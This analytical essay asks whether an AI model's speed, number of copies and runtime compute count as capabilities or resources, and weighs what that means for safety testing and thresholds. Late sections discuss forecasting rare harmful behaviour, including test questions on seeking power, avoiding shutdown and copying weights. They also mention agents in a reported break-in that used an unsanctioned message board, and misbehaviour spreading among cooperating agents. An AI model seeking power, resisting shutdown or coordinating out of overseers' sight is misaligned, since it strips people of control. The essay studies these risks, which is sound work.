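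One reply is that the base models may have been guessing. A model can reason badly and still get the right number, and it has more chances to do so as *k* grows. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

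Guessing probably explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one set of school maths problems. The base model answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound solution. They also found the crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning, though they checked its reliability by hand.

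Wen and colleagues also offer a proof. Let *α* be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, *β* the chance that faulty reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Their training method scores each attempt against the average of its group, so an attempt with correct reasoning has an expected score of

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where *σ* is the spread of rewards within the group. This is positive whenever *α* exceeds *β*, so on average training makes correct reasoning more common. Yue and colleagues could accept all of this, because more frequent correct reasoning is what saves attempts. The proof also assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward and training on that problem has nothing to reinforce, a limit that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement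 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also stresses.

A model can get past that limit by learning on easier problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the long one 36% of the time. The training makes the long problem feasible just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

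According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that its base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. The gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles about letter shapes, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* also trained a model in stages on an artificial family of problems that required new strategies, and the model learned to solve all of them.

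Follow-up work in 2026 has given mixed results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to about 41%, which the paper attributes partly to a modest, real improvement in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the crossover again in a newer 14-billion-weight model. Training raised its first-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

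Agents that use tools might gain more, because they can learn to base each search on the result of the last. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to look things up, then gave it 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the trained model solved five that the base model never did and failed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

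Five questions is a small sample for that conclusion. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the base model may have been able to answer some of the five. On 100 maths problems, which weren't part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three, which shows how much the counts can vary by chance.

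The experiments support Yue and colleagues for fairly short training of small models on mathematics and code, but they don't establish a general rule that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, while xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training. Without a good verifier to identify the correct answer, a base model's one success in 200 attempts is also of little use, so extra attempts can't replace a trained model that usually gets the answer right the first time.

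### Judgement measured in saved compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This skill sounds much more like intelligence than like a resource, yet the benchmark reports it in units of compute. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Each run has 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip.

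Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. They then compared the two runs at the final score of whichever did worse. If *h(s)* is the number of chip-hours a run takes to reach score *s*, the model's *compute multiplier* on a problem is

$$\frac{h_{\text{expert}}(s)}{h_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

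A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Here the value of good judgement can be measured in chip-hours, and more thinking can partly make up for a lack of it. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval included no improvement, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5. The total cost was 42% higher than with Opus 5.5. An operator could therefore apparently get similar results from a newer model or from more tokens, and either would save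 experimental compute.

The multiplier is a weaker guide to what a researcher could achieve with more hardware. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts matched its final score with about 7% of its chip time. But o1 would not necessarily match the experts if it had 14 times as long, because older models like it often kept adjusting the settings of their first solution without improving it much. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that the multiplier applies to time on one chip. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a second chip only allows more experiments in each round.

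The choice of unit also affects how fast progress looks. If Jaffe and Sherburn ignore compute and compare only final scores with the experts', the best models' results double every 14.6 months rather than every three months. When extra hours raise a score only slowly, a slightly better score can correspond to many more hours.

### What a common price leaves out

Two systems with the same score can still perform differently when their runtime compute changes. For example, two Hex players might be equally strong even though one has a well-trained network and a small search, while the other has a weaker network and a large search. If both have to move immediately, without searching, the first will probably win easily. The exchange rate between training and runtime compute was correct for the original conditions, but it may not hold under others.

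Sometimes no amount of runtime compute can replace training. A model that has never seen someone's phone number, and has no way to look it up, can't work it out by thinking for longer. It could list all ten billion ten-digit numbers, but somebody else would have to recognise the right one. Extra tokens also barely improved the medical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues tested, which may be a milder case of the same limit.

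Training can't always replace runtime compute. A network can do only a limited number of successive steps per token, so a calculation that needs more steps than that takes extra tokens, however well the network is trained, unless it can memorise the results.

The exchange rates therefore weaken one argument for a sharp distinction between capability and resources, which is that only training can raise performance. They don't show that the distinction is meaningless. More training could have produced the same score on the same test as more runtime compute, but the two systems might still perform differently on another test or with less time.

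## Where to draw the line between capability and resource

Two systems with the same score can perform differently when someone changes their runtime compute, so it helps to separate what belongs to a system from the conditions it works under. Auditors need such a separation because they test an AI system in one setting and other people then use it elsewhere. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a scheme for this purpose. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, sort capabilities by the affordances a system has to work with:

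- **Absolute capabilities** are what a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is.

Their main example is a trained system in cold storage. Nobody has loaded it onto a computer, so it can't act as a chatbot and can't do anything to change that. It still has the absolute capability, because it would act as a chatbot if somebody loaded and ran it. To illustrate reachable capabilities, they describe a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator.

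If *D(a)* is the set of things a system can do with affordances *a*, its absolute capabilities are everything it can do with at least one possible set of affordances:

$$\text{absolute capabilities} = \bigcup_{a} D(a)$$

A new affordance can add a task to a system's contextual capabilities but not to its absolute capabilities, which already cover every possible set of affordances. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) similarly describes affordances as defining which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express.

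### Where runtime compute falls

Sharkey and colleagues define affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world", which seems to include chips. The storage example supports this reading, since the stored system lacks only a computer to run on and someone to start it. If runtime compute is an affordance, adding more of it can increase a system's contextual capabilities but not its absolute capabilities.

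However, runtime compute is missing from the framework's list of what determines a system's affordances. The list covers how widely people distribute the system, its interfaces and scaffolding, whether it learns online, and its guardrails. The framework discusses compute at length elsewhere, but only the compute used in training.

Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts as part of the AI system because they strongly influence what it can do, but they also list scaffolding among the things that determine the system's affordances. The definitions also allow a token budget to be classed either way. A token budget strongly influences what a system can do, so by the same reasoning it could be part of the system. Raising the budget from one million tokens to fifty million would then create a new system, possibly with more absolute capabilities. If the budget is an affordance instead, the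 old system already had those capabilities.

### Unlimited sampling

Treating compute as an affordance leads to a worse problem, because "any hypothetical set of affordances" would include unlimited compute. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a number is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The chance of a whole text is the product of the chances of its tokens, so every finite text has some chance too.

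Suppose the text is a particular correct proof, 1,000 tokens long. A network that chose evenly among 100,000 possible tokens would write it once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts on average. A good model that gave each successive token of the proof a 99% chance would write it about once in 23,000. With unlimited attempts, both would almost certainly write it eventually, and if a proof checker could pick it out, both systems would deliver it. The same goes for any other text that something can recognise as right, so all language models would have the same absolute capabilities, as would a simple program that printed every possible text in order of length.

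The definition of absolute capability allows any hypothetical arrangement, so it covers texts that a particular setup may never produce. Operators often set the software to ignore unlikely tokens, and computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but an operator could change those settings.

Sharkey and colleagues could also reply that they count only useful "behaviors" and exclude the random output of an untrained system. This excludes the network that picks every token with equal probability, if we judge usefulness by how the output was produced. But it doesn't exclude a weak trained model whose outputs all look like real attempts at the proof and which succeeds once in ten billion attempts.

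Absolute capability can therefore distinguish models only if its definition limits compute and specifies what help the system may have in recognising a right answer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) start from the same fact about softmax in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, but they instead count a question as within a model's capability only if each attempt has a probability of success above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

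Such a threshold amounts to a budget of attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 100, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, while at 1 in 1,000 it takes about 3,000. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has the capability under the 1-in-1,000 threshold but not under the 1-in-100 threshold. The number of attempts in a test also limits what we can conclude from failure. After 256 failures on a question, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of success was below about 1.2%.

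*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a lower one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. This allows for tasks a model solves only sometimes, which seems more accurate than a single cutoff, though someone still has to choose both thresholds.

### General abilities, equipment and luck

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racquet and ball.

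Absolute and contextual capabilities are similar to these. The system in cold storage is like the player without a racquet, or the vase in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, which is still fragile when wrapped in bubble wrap. The comparison explains why a model keeps its capabilities when its operator switches it off.

The racquet comparison is less helpful with extra compute. The player needs a racquet to serve at all, whereas a model that already has some compute may use more of it to make another thousand attempts. A closer comparison is Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime. Kenny denied that this player has the ability to hit the bull.

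The philosopher Romy Jaster's account explains why. In simplified form, someone is able to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. The hopeless player lacks the ability if each situation is a single throw, but he may succeed in most situations if each is a lifetime of throws, with a friend who records any bullseye. The account therefore can't be applied to repeated sampling until someone decides how many attempts make up one situation.

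Another of Kenny's examples shows what a verifier adds. He can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request from a face-down pack. If he may turn over five cards and keep one, he will find a red card about 97% of the time. He is no better at picking face-down cards, but he can now check several before choosing. Repeated sampling with a proof checker gives a model's operator the same advantage.

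Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on what someone is like internally, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. This distinction is useful for AI systems only after we have decided what the system includes. Speed depends on the system's surroundings if the system is just its weights, but it is internal if the system is a running instance, including the chips.

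### The conditional analysis

According to the traditional *conditional analysis*, someone can do something if they would do it were they to try. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted this to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

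They propose testing whether an output is directed at a task by varying the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, changing the first number to 24 should change the answer to 58, and rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave the answer the same. A random text generator fails this test because its output doesn't depend on the question, so even if it happens to produce a correct proof, that is no evidence that it can prove theorems.

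This excludes random output better than requiring the output to be useful, but it doesn't limit runtime compute. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat the sampling method and surrounding software as background conditions. Runtime compute seems to belong with these, so "some background conditions" could again include ten billion attempts and a proof checker. The weak model's attempts are all directed at the proof, and the whole arrangement reliably produces one.

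They could answer that each attempt has to be reliable on its own. That works for separate samples, but not for a long run in which a model writes a program, sees it fail and corrects it. Such a run might count as one attempt or fifty. If we count each draft as an attempt, a careful programmer who always needs several drafts would count as unable to write the program.

### Are they resources because the weights stay the same?

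The simplest argument for treating speed, copies and compute as resources has two premises:

1. A model's capabilities depend only on its weights.
2. Speed, the number of copies and runtime compute can all change while the weights stay the same.

It follows that changing any of the three leaves the model's capabilities unchanged.

The second premise is plainly true, but anyone who thinks capability depends on a budget will reject the first. One argument for the first premise is that the weights are what a developer trains and publishes, and people say they are using the same model when they run the same weights on different hardware. Another is that some measures of a model involve no choice of token budget. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one of these, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its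 training.

Researchers measure the loss from the probability that the model gives to each successive token of an existing text. The model writes nothing, so nobody has to decide how long it may think. But it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the loss describes performance at one very small compute budget. As Kaplan points out, the loss also doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ greatly in what they can do with a million tokens.

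The conclusion that capability stays the same has another problem. The model in the earlier example fails to carry out a cyberattack with one million tokens and succeeds with fifty million. If its capability hasn't changed, either it could carry out the attack all along or it still can't. The first answer requires a limit on the budget to avoid the unlimited-sampling problem. The second assumes, without a reason, that the smaller budget is the one that counts.

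A defender can reply that the skill of using compute is part of the model and the compute isn't, just as a violinist's skill is part of her and her violin isn't. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) provides some evidence for such a skill. It tested several models at different token budgets and found that whether longer reasoning made answers worse depended mainly on the model rather than on the question. The reply seems right, but it changes the view, because no single score can express a capability that includes how well a model uses different amounts of compute.

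### Are they capabilities because a model does nothing without them?

The opposite argument starts from what a system can actually do:

1. A capability is something a system can do.
2. Weights with no compute can't do anything.
3. Whatever a system needs in order to do anything is part of its capability.

So compute is part of capability, and on this view speed and copies are too, because they are ways of supplying it.

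The third premise is too broad. A violinist can't play without oxygen, but oxygen isn't part of her musical ability. The same premise would make the data centre's cooling system and the customer's payments part of a model's capability. The second premise shows only that a model needs some compute, which doesn't settle whether the difference between one million tokens and fifty million is a matter of capability or resources.

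In a better version of the argument, without the third premise, capabilities belong to the whole deployed system, including its hardware. We already treat a coordinated group of agents as a system of its own. If an AI system attacks someone's computer, that person has to deal with a running system and may not care which part of its success came from the weights.

This version is coherent, but it makes capability change all the time. If a provider's service runs at half speed during busy hours, the system is less capable during those hours. That may be acceptable for a service, but it is more awkward when two customers run the same model with different compute budgets, because they then have two systems with separate capabilities. A test of one would be evidence about the other only because they share weights and we know something about how performance varies with the budget.

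### Capability as the whole curve

That relationship between budget and performance is the basis of a third view:

1. What a run achieves depends on both the weights and the resources.
2. Nothing in the weights makes one budget the correct one.
3. A description of a model's capability should include what the weights contribute at every budget, and leave out what the operator supplies.

On this view, a model's capability is the whole curve of its performance against resources, and the operator's resources determine where on that curve it operates. The curve is Hanson's production function with the features of the mind held fixed. The measured curves for maths and cybersecurity support the first premise.

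*LLM Complexity* (2026) gives a formal version. It defines a model's accuracy as the share of problems it answers correctly, given the type of problem *c*, its size *n* and the token budget *b*:

$$\text{Acc}(c, n, b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y]\bigr]$$

Here *y* is the right answer, *ŷ* is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. To measure the curve, the researchers had a model reason for 16,000 tokens, cut off the reasoning at various points from 1,000 tokens onwards, and made the model answer from what it had written so far. This gives every point on the curve from one run, so differences between budgets don't come from random variation between runs. But the model got no warning of the cutoff. If it had known it had only 1,000 tokens, it might have planned differently and done better.

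Everything in the argument from unlimited sampling is consistent with the curve view. With a perfect verifier, the random network and the good model both approach 100% success on the proof, but their curves are very different. The good model gets close after some tens of thousands of attempts, whereas the random network needs a number of attempts that is 5,000 digits long.

Most models stop reasoning by themselves once they have an answer. Developers train them to stop where they do partly to save money, and operators can tell them to continue, so stopping early is better understood as one reason a model's curve flattens than as the model's natural budget. Someone who does treat the stopping point as a natural budget could challenge the second premise.

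Performance depends on the number of copies, their speed, the deadline, the scaffold and the verifier as well as on tokens, so it is also misleading to speak of a single curve. Testing four budgets, three group sizes and three deadlines, each with and without a verifier, would take 72 tests. No one will test every combination of these factors, so testers have to choose the ones that matter. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at both ends of the budget range. Large budgets show what well-resourced users could achieve, and small ones show what people with little money could, including those who would misuse the model. They also warn that a curve may level off because the tester limited the number of turns or the running time, so a measured curve partly reflects how the test was set up.

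Finally, people often want to know simply whether a model can do something. One approach from the philosophy of language is to let the answer depend on what the speaker means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane's bike has been stolen, and whether it is true to say that she can ride it depends on whether the speaker means her skill or her present situation. A small firm that asks whether a model can find flaws in its software presumably means at a price the firm could pay, while an intelligence agency may mean at a much higher price. The encyclopedia notes the objection that a person's abilities shouldn't depend on what speakers are interested in. The curve view avoids this objection, because the speaker's interests affect only which point on the curve the question is about.

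### When curves cross

The curve view has a cost, which is that it may be impossible to say which of two models is more capable. Suppose two invented models have these success rates on a set of tasks:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 40% |
| 1 million | 62% | 60% |
| 10 million | 68% | 80% |

Model A gains 6 points from each tenfold increase in tokens and Model B gains 20, so B overtakes A at about 1.4 million tokens. A company that answers thousands of routine questions would get better results from A, while a government that wants to solve a few very hard problems would prefer B.

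Which model has the higher average score depends on how much weight each budget gets. With equal weights, A leads by 59% to 50%. If only the two larger budgets count, B leads by 70% to 65%. The weights reflect how people will use the models, so they can't come from the models.

"The same budget" is also ambiguous unless the unit is specified, because a comparison in tokens can give a different result from one in dollars. If A costs $10 per million tokens and B costs $50, then $100 buys 10 million tokens of A but only 2 million of B. With $100 each, A solves 68% of the tasks and B solves 66%, even though B solves more when both have 10 million tokens.

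The curves of real models also cross. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* found that the ranking of models on a benchmark changed with the token budget, and described the result as a family of rankings rather than one. The paper also presents a system that chooses which model should answer each question. The token budget was more useful for that choice than any feature of the question's wording.

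Even at a fixed budget, a single ranking can hide large differences in what models are good at. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of 80 tasks that students set for AI agents, found that some pairs of models did well on much the same tasks while others had quite different strengths. It concludes that the leading models don't lie on a single scale of ability. Describing models accurately therefore means giving up a simple ranking, and a single score only hides this. On the curve view, we can still say that one model is more capable than another when its curve is higher at every budget people care about.

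### Four tests

We could also look for a property that distinguishes resources from capabilities, and check speed, copies and compute for it separately. Four plausible tests give these results:

| Test | Speed | Copies | Compute on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The operator | The operator, or a model that can start helpers | The operator sets a limit, but the model may stop earlier |
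| Can it serve another use? | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Does it change which tasks succeed? | Only with a deadline | Sometimes | Often |
| Does it travel with the weights? | No | No | No |

Control is the least useful test for separating capability from resources. A company that runs its own model controls the weights and the chips, while a customer of that company may control only the token limit. Anyone who downloads an open model can also alter its weights. Under this test, the same speedup would count as a capability or a resource depending on who owned the equipment.

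It also gives a mixed answer for compute, because the number of tokens used depends partly on the model. In AcademiClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the most, averaging 2.86 million tokens per run, but its longer runs didn't get higher scores. *AcademiClaw* attributes this to agents lacking a good way to decide when to stop. It may also be partly because agents are likely to use more tokens on tasks they find difficult. Either way, the model decides whether to keep working, even when the operator pays for the compute.

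The test of other uses follows the provisional definition of a resource, and a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also proposed it. A chip-hour fits this definition, but the weights don't, because answering one question doesn't use them up. Copies fit because each occupies memory and chip time. Speed usually fits too, because running one instance faster reduces a fleet's total output, but speculative decoding can increase speed without reducing that output.

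This is a good definition of a resource, but it doesn't show that resources can't be part of a capability. A person's attention can serve many goals and runs out when they use it for one, yet psychologists count the capacity for sustained attention as a mental ability. Whether something fits the definition also depends on circumstances. If half the chips in a data centre are idle at night, generating extra tokens takes no computing power away from other work until morning.

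Speed, copies and compute differ most in whether they change which tasks succeed, or only how many and how soon. Without a deadline, speed changes only how soon a system finishes. Copies mostly increase the number of tasks completed, but they can also find a solution that one attempt would miss, or divide a project too large for one instance. More compute on one task often lets a system succeed where it would otherwise fail. Anthropic similarly describes effort as a matter of capability and fast mode as a matter of service.

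But the test assumes a limit on compute. A thousand copies that each make one attempt can't find more solutions than a single instance that makes a thousand. The copies count as expanding what is possible only if the single instance would have stopped after one. With no limit, every text is already possible, so extra compute can't make any more texts possible.

The last test is to consider what would go with the weights if someone copied them to another data centre. The model's knowledge and skills would go with them, and so would the way it uses a long run. The chips would not, so the new owner would have to pay again for speed, copies and compute. By this test, all three are resources and the shape of the curve is part of the model's capability, so the test fits the curve view best.

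The test needs one adjustment for scaffolds, prompts, stored notes and the software that coordinates a group of agents, all of which are separate from the weights but equally easy to copy. If we want to know what a whole AI system can do, it makes sense to include every file that the new owner would receive. The software that lets 1,000 agents share their work then counts as part of the system, while the hardware for running them is still a resource.

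Speed is partly a capability and partly a resource. A smaller model needs fewer operations per token wherever it runs. If a developer compresses a model so that it runs twice as fast on the same chips, the improvement is part of the model file, and anyone who copies the file gets it. If the operator doubles the speed by buying better chips, users may notice the same change, but someone who copies the file doesn't get the improvement.

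## Safety thresholds, testing and limits on compute

If speed, copies and runtime compute count as resources, a developer can finish a model, find that it is dangerous at fifty million tokens per task, and sell it with a limit of one million. The developer has to judge the model at the largest compute budget anyone could give it if they count as part of its capability. The sensible policy depends mostly on who controls the chips the model runs on.

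A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cap the tokens per task, the number of instances per customer and the speed, and offer more to customers whose identity it has checked. However, customers can get around these limits. If the cap is a million tokens per task, a customer with 50 accounts can make 50 attempts of that length, which on many kinds of question is at least as good as one long run. Long projects are harder to split, but an agent can write notes at the end of one session and load them in the next. The company therefore has to monitor the total use by people who may be acting together, as well as the size of each task.

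Once the weights are public, nobody can ration the model this way. Ord adds that running a model, unlike training it, doesn't require one enormous data centre. The work can be spread across many providers, which makes data-centre monitoring, know-your-customer rules and chip export controls less effective. He also thinks that high runtime costs make stolen or public weights somewhat less valuable to anyone who wants to serve many users, since they would still have to pay for the chips. But someone who wants only a few answers, for example about obtaining chemical or biological weapons, could afford to spend a great deal on each one.

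For an open model, then, the relevant budget is the largest one a user might have. The budget must still be finite, because with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce every possible text. The tester therefore has to specify a user and how much that user can spend. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rate, a million dollars buys 25 billion output tokens, 250 times the limit in the AI Security Institute's longest cybersecurity runs.

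### From test runs to real ones

Even at the right budget, a tester runs a model far fewer times than its users will. If a behaviour has the same chance *p* of appearing in each of *n* independent runs, the pass@k formula gives its chance of appearing at least once, and the expected number of appearances is *np*. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per run has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs. In ten million runs by users, it would appear ten times on average, and the chance of it never appearing is about 1 in 22,000.

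If a behaviour never appears in ten thousand test runs, its probability per run, *p*, is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, it would still appear about 3,000 times in ten million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without the behaviour. If each run produces a million tokens and costs $40, that comes to $120 million. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between long runs, which show what the model can do, and a large number of runs, which can reveal rare behaviours.

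The number of cases per day depends on the operator's hardware. If *m* instances each write *r* tokens a day and a run takes *ℓ* tokens, then

$$\text{expected cases per day} = p \times \frac{m\,r}{\ell}$$

Doubling the speed increases how often a rare behaviour appears by as much as doubling the number of copies. A fleet that writes a million tokens a second completes 8.6 million runs a day if each run is 10,000 tokens long, so a one-in-a-million behaviour appears eight or nine times a day. If each run is ten million tokens long, the fleet completes only 8,640 a day, and the same behaviour appears about once in four months. But *p*, the probability of the behaviour in each run, may not stay the same, since an agent that works for ten million tokens has many more chances to do something it shouldn't.

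### Forecasting behaviour that the test never showed

The calculation so far uses one value of *p* for every run. But some requests are far more likely than others to produce a bad result, and a tester can use those differences. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimates the risk from large numbers of queries by testing a few hundred.

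They first measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that the model refused in one trial might still produce harmful instructions once in 10,000 trials. For a specific harmful sentence, the tester can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities without generating any text. For a broader behaviour, the tester has to sample many answers to the same query.

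Most of the danger often comes from the few riskiest queries, so the method tracks how the worst one gets worse as the number of queries grows. If *pₙ* is the elicitation probability that about one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then for large *n* the method assumes

$$-\log p_n = A\,n^{-c}$$

where *A* and *c* are positive constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. To estimate the constants, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line, on suitably transformed scales, to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They then extended the line to larger numbers.

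Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, a chance of about 1 in 460, and about 1.8 for 100,000 queries, a chance of about 1 in 60. A small test in which nothing went wrong can therefore be used to predict trouble in a larger deployment.

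To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was giving one specific sentence containing harmful information. 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

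Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses presumably involved probabilities so small that either the forecast or the actual value would be reassuring. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

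In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was dangerous, because many small chances add up.

Another experiment applied the method to misaligned behaviour, using 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases, where no prompt in the test had pushed that chance above one half. A model's answers to such questions may not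 match what it does on a long task with tools.

The method has been right often enough to be useful, but it has been tested only on extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. It also relies on just the ten riskiest queries in a test. If one query in ten million contains whatever triggers a behaviour, the ten riskiest in a test of 1,000 may give no hint of it. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of thing as the testers, but attackers try something else when an approach fails. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), later techniques typically look only for specific features of the output, keep the prompt fixed or need access to the model's internal workings.

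### When the runs aren't independent

Adding up the chances from separate runs also assumes that no run affects another. Suppose an operator arranges ten million runs as 10,000 groups of 1,000 agents, and each agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of starting some bad behaviour. About ten groups will contain an agent that starts it. That means about ten cases if the agents can't communicate, but about 10,000 if everyone in an affected group copies the first agent, and those 10,000 agents will be in groups that can act together. Nobody could distinguish these two situations by testing single agents.

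Weaker influence between agents can also multiply misbehaviour. If each agent that misbehaves leads an average of *R* others to do the same, and *R* is below 1, each original case becomes an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases in total. At *R* = 0.9, that is ten cases. If *R* is above 1, the behaviour can spread through most of a large group. Influence may also help the operator, if agents notice odd behaviour and report it.

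In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents had a message board that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have. Tests of isolated agents don't include messages from other agents, so the forecasting method's assumption that test and deployment queries are similar fails once the copies interact. A tester could instead treat a whole group as the unit and estimate the chance that it misbehaves. But 10,000 tests of 1,000-agent groups would take ten million agent runs, as many as the deployment in the example.

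### Budgets in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that specify how dangerous a model has to be before they add stronger safeguards. If performance depends on the budget, such a threshold needs one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and was still the current version in early December. Its table of thresholds describes the resources of the people involved more precisely than those of the model:

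| Threshold | What it assumes about resources |
|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Users with basic technical training, with no sum of money given |
| Help with new kinds of such weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Competitive costs, meaning "within a factor of 5" |
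| Dramatically faster AI progress | Twice the normal rate |

None of the entries gives a token budget, a speed or a number of copies. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The entry on new weapons still implies a large token budget, since a team with millions of dollars could spend much of that money on tokens. A test that spent only a few dollars per task would leave that threshold largely unexamined.

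The condition on replacing researchers covers both the number of copies and their cost. A company must be able to run enough instances to do the work of its whole research staff, for no more than about five times what the staff cost. A model that could do all of that work at 20 times the human cost wouldn't meet the condition, but it would if running costs then fell fourfold in a year, even with the same weights. A company applying this threshold therefore needs to re-examine old models when prices fall, as well as test new ones.

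For the condition on faster progress, by contrast, Anthropic counts a doubling only if the automation of research could plausibly explain much of it, as opposed to other factors such as more staff or more compute. This distinction is clear enough when a company uses new chips for a bigger training run, but much less clear when it uses them to run twice as many AI researchers, because the extra compute is then also the extra automation.

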